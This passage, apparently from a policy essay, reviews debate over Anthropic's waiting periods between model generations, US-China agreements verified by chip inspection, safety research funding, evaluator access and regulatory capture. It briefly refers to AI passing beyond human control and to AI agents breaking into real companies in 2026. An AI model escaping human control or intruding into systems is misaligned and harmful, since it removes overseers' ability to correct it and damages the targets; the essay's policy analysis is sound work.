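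A simpler calculation by Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds that Anthropic's 14-day wait per generation would gain humanity 84 days. This assumes that AI passes beyond human control after six more generations of Claude and that Anthropic makes no progress during the waits. The figure is three times Lifland's four weeks because the company in Lifland's simulation keeps working with its older models. Häggström thinks humans may lose control much sooner than six generations from now. He wants Anthropic to stop altogether, whatever its rivals do, a strategy that Mowshowitz also defends in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

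Amodei answers the charge that this is too little by calling the 14-day wait a first step and arguing that six weeks is a substantial sacrifice when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both claims can be true even if the delays do little to reduce the danger. A company that practises a short wait learns how to apply the rule, which would help if Congress later required a longer wait.

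### An agreement between countries

Lifland's deeper objection is that Amodei writes as if one country could slow down for long enough to make the risk very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years, far more than the American lead over China allows. If he is right, one country's laws can only gain time for negotiations.

There are two detailed proposals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for over two decades, want a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous kinds of research, while letting people keep using present-day AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* would pause frontier development for a couple of years while the industry developed ways to continue safely. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes the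 plan as more favourable to growth than its reputation suggests, but compares its account of leaders suddenly acting wisely to a fairy tale.

Checking a rival country is harder than checking a company. An American regulator could rely on auditors with staff access and legally protected whistleblowers, but a rival government can hide data centres, pressure witnesses and tamper with equipment. The AI Futures Project therefore wants physical checks, such as taps on the cables between chips, or changes to data centres that let them run existing models but not train new ones. It suggests that countries start preparing now to prevent large stocks of chips from falling outside any future agreement. Without such preparation, the only quick and convincing way to stop AI development might be for both sides to switch off most of their advanced chips.

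These tools don't exist yet in a form that either government would trust, which is why the employees asked for them in July. Chips are at least well suited to inspection. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that frontier AI needs enormous amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments leverage they wouldn't have over a technology anyone could build at home. The essay is still fairly pessimistic about restraint, particularly across borders.

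In 2026 the two governments had got as far as a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. According to Alberto, the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect American dominance. The proposal combined talks with continued limits on chip exports, so Beijing had some reason to read it that way.

### Speeding up protection

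A society can also gain safety without making AI slower overall. In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. For AI, this would mean more work on alignment, monitoring, computer security and vaccines, and less on abilities such as designing pathogens or automating AI research.

If safety researchers in Gan's 18-month scenario learned twice as fast, their work would reduce the last model's hazard to 4.5% of what it would have been without that work, instead of 21%. But doubling their funding wouldn't necessarily double how fast they learn.

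Anthropic's six-week delay probably did more good by freeing people and computers for safety work than by postponing anything. The company moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, with more than a hundred others to follow, and says it found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It now trains and runs its most sensitive models only on tightly restricted computers. It could have done all this without delaying a model, but only by taking people and computers from other work.

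It is hard to tell which research is protective. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began partly as safety research and then helped turn language models into products that millions of people wanted. Waiting periods have the same problem, because Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts safety work and the company decides which work qualifies.

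The AI Futures Project's publication rule is meant to discourage companies from using their safety allocation to make models more capable, since they would be paying for research and giving the results to their competitors. But companies may keep their production methods out of research they have to publish, which would make it less relevant to the models people use. The group would therefore start with 5% of computing power and raise the share only if the work proved useful.

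### Who checks, and who benefits?

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider could have known Anthropic delayed its training run. Nobody outside the company had seen the original November date, and Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to resume. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay to investors on 26 October, as a risk to the business. Tech Trenches accepts that the company did move something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal penalties.

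Embedded evaluators could check such things, and METR already works inside Anthropic. But according to Mowshowitz, the companies haven't given evaluators everything an employee would see, because they have trade secrets to protect. He worries that a company could meet a legal duty to report risks with a document written only for that purpose. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill for access can't easily complain, which is a good argument for requiring access by law.

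Some limits are also harder to define than to check. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pausing". A waiting period partly avoids this problem because an inspector mainly needs to know when a model finished training and what the company used it for.

*Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports two other objections from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company. He thinks rules that only companies with large legal departments can handle would let the leading companies write the law and shut out newcomers. He also complains that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who could switch it off.

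The first objection is stronger against licensing and paperwork than against limits on speed. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would not affect most start-ups. A waiting period hurts the leader most, because it has to leave the best new model unused while rivals catch up. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and courts to hold careless companies liable, and a company seeking shelter from regulation would not normally ask for either. Still, a newcomer that reached the frontier would have to build a compliance department just as it was trying to overtake companies that already had one.

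Le Pogam's point about officials is partly wrong. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed limiting the power to block a release to cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In November he added that officials should follow a defined procedure. But he has said little about what would stop a president from pressuring the agency. An official who judges whether a model is safe enough can punish a disfavoured company under the pretext of caution. The AI Futures Project considers this a reason to prefer caps on computing power, which apply equally to everyone and leave clearer evidence if someone cheats. These cruder rules are therefore safer to give to a government that people don't trust, though they slow harmless work as well as dangerous work.

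Some critics would rather rely on lawsuits than on any regulator. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep liability but doubt that it is enough. A company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, so the threat of being sued gives it too little reason to prevent the worst accidents.

### If AGI is decades away

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress think the government should begin with "low-regret" measures, which have little downside if the danger turns out to be exaggerated. They say policymakers can then prepare for a slowdown without first accepting that AI research is about to automate itself.

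Reporting incidents, testing models and securing them against theft clearly pass this test. AI agents broke into real companies in 2026, and criminals could use similar agents whether or not AGI is near. People who dismiss talk of extinction can support such measures. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* doubts that AI will act on motives of its own, but argues that software can do terrible damage without any. It expects the necessary remedies to be less sweeping than either side claims.

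Capability thresholds also impose little burden if progress is slow, since they have no effect until a model crosses one. A poorly chosen threshold is the exception. A limit on perplexity, for example, could stop companies at a number that turns out to be unrelated to danger, and they could not continue until researchers reached a milestone in monitoring. Likewise, if AI contributes little to its own development for the next thirty years, a waiting period that keeps each new model out of research for 60 days will barely slow progress, though companies would still have to keep records and admit inspectors.

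Tools for verifying an international agreement may be even more useful if AGI is distant, because engineers would have time to build them and rival governments to test them. Some tools would become obsolete as chips changed, but trained inspectors and agreed procedures for exchanging evidence between governments that distrust each other would stay useful for longer.

A pause or a tight cap on research is much harder to justify on those terms. If companies could spend only 5% of their computing power on better models for thirty years, patients and everyone else would lose decades of progress, and the cap might reduce risk only slightly if dangerous systems were never close. Officials could reduce that loss by writing the cap now and letting it take effect only when AI reaches a measured level of ability in AI research, such as automating nearly all coding. They would need tests that companies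 cannot game, and would have to keep them up to date for as long as the law stood.
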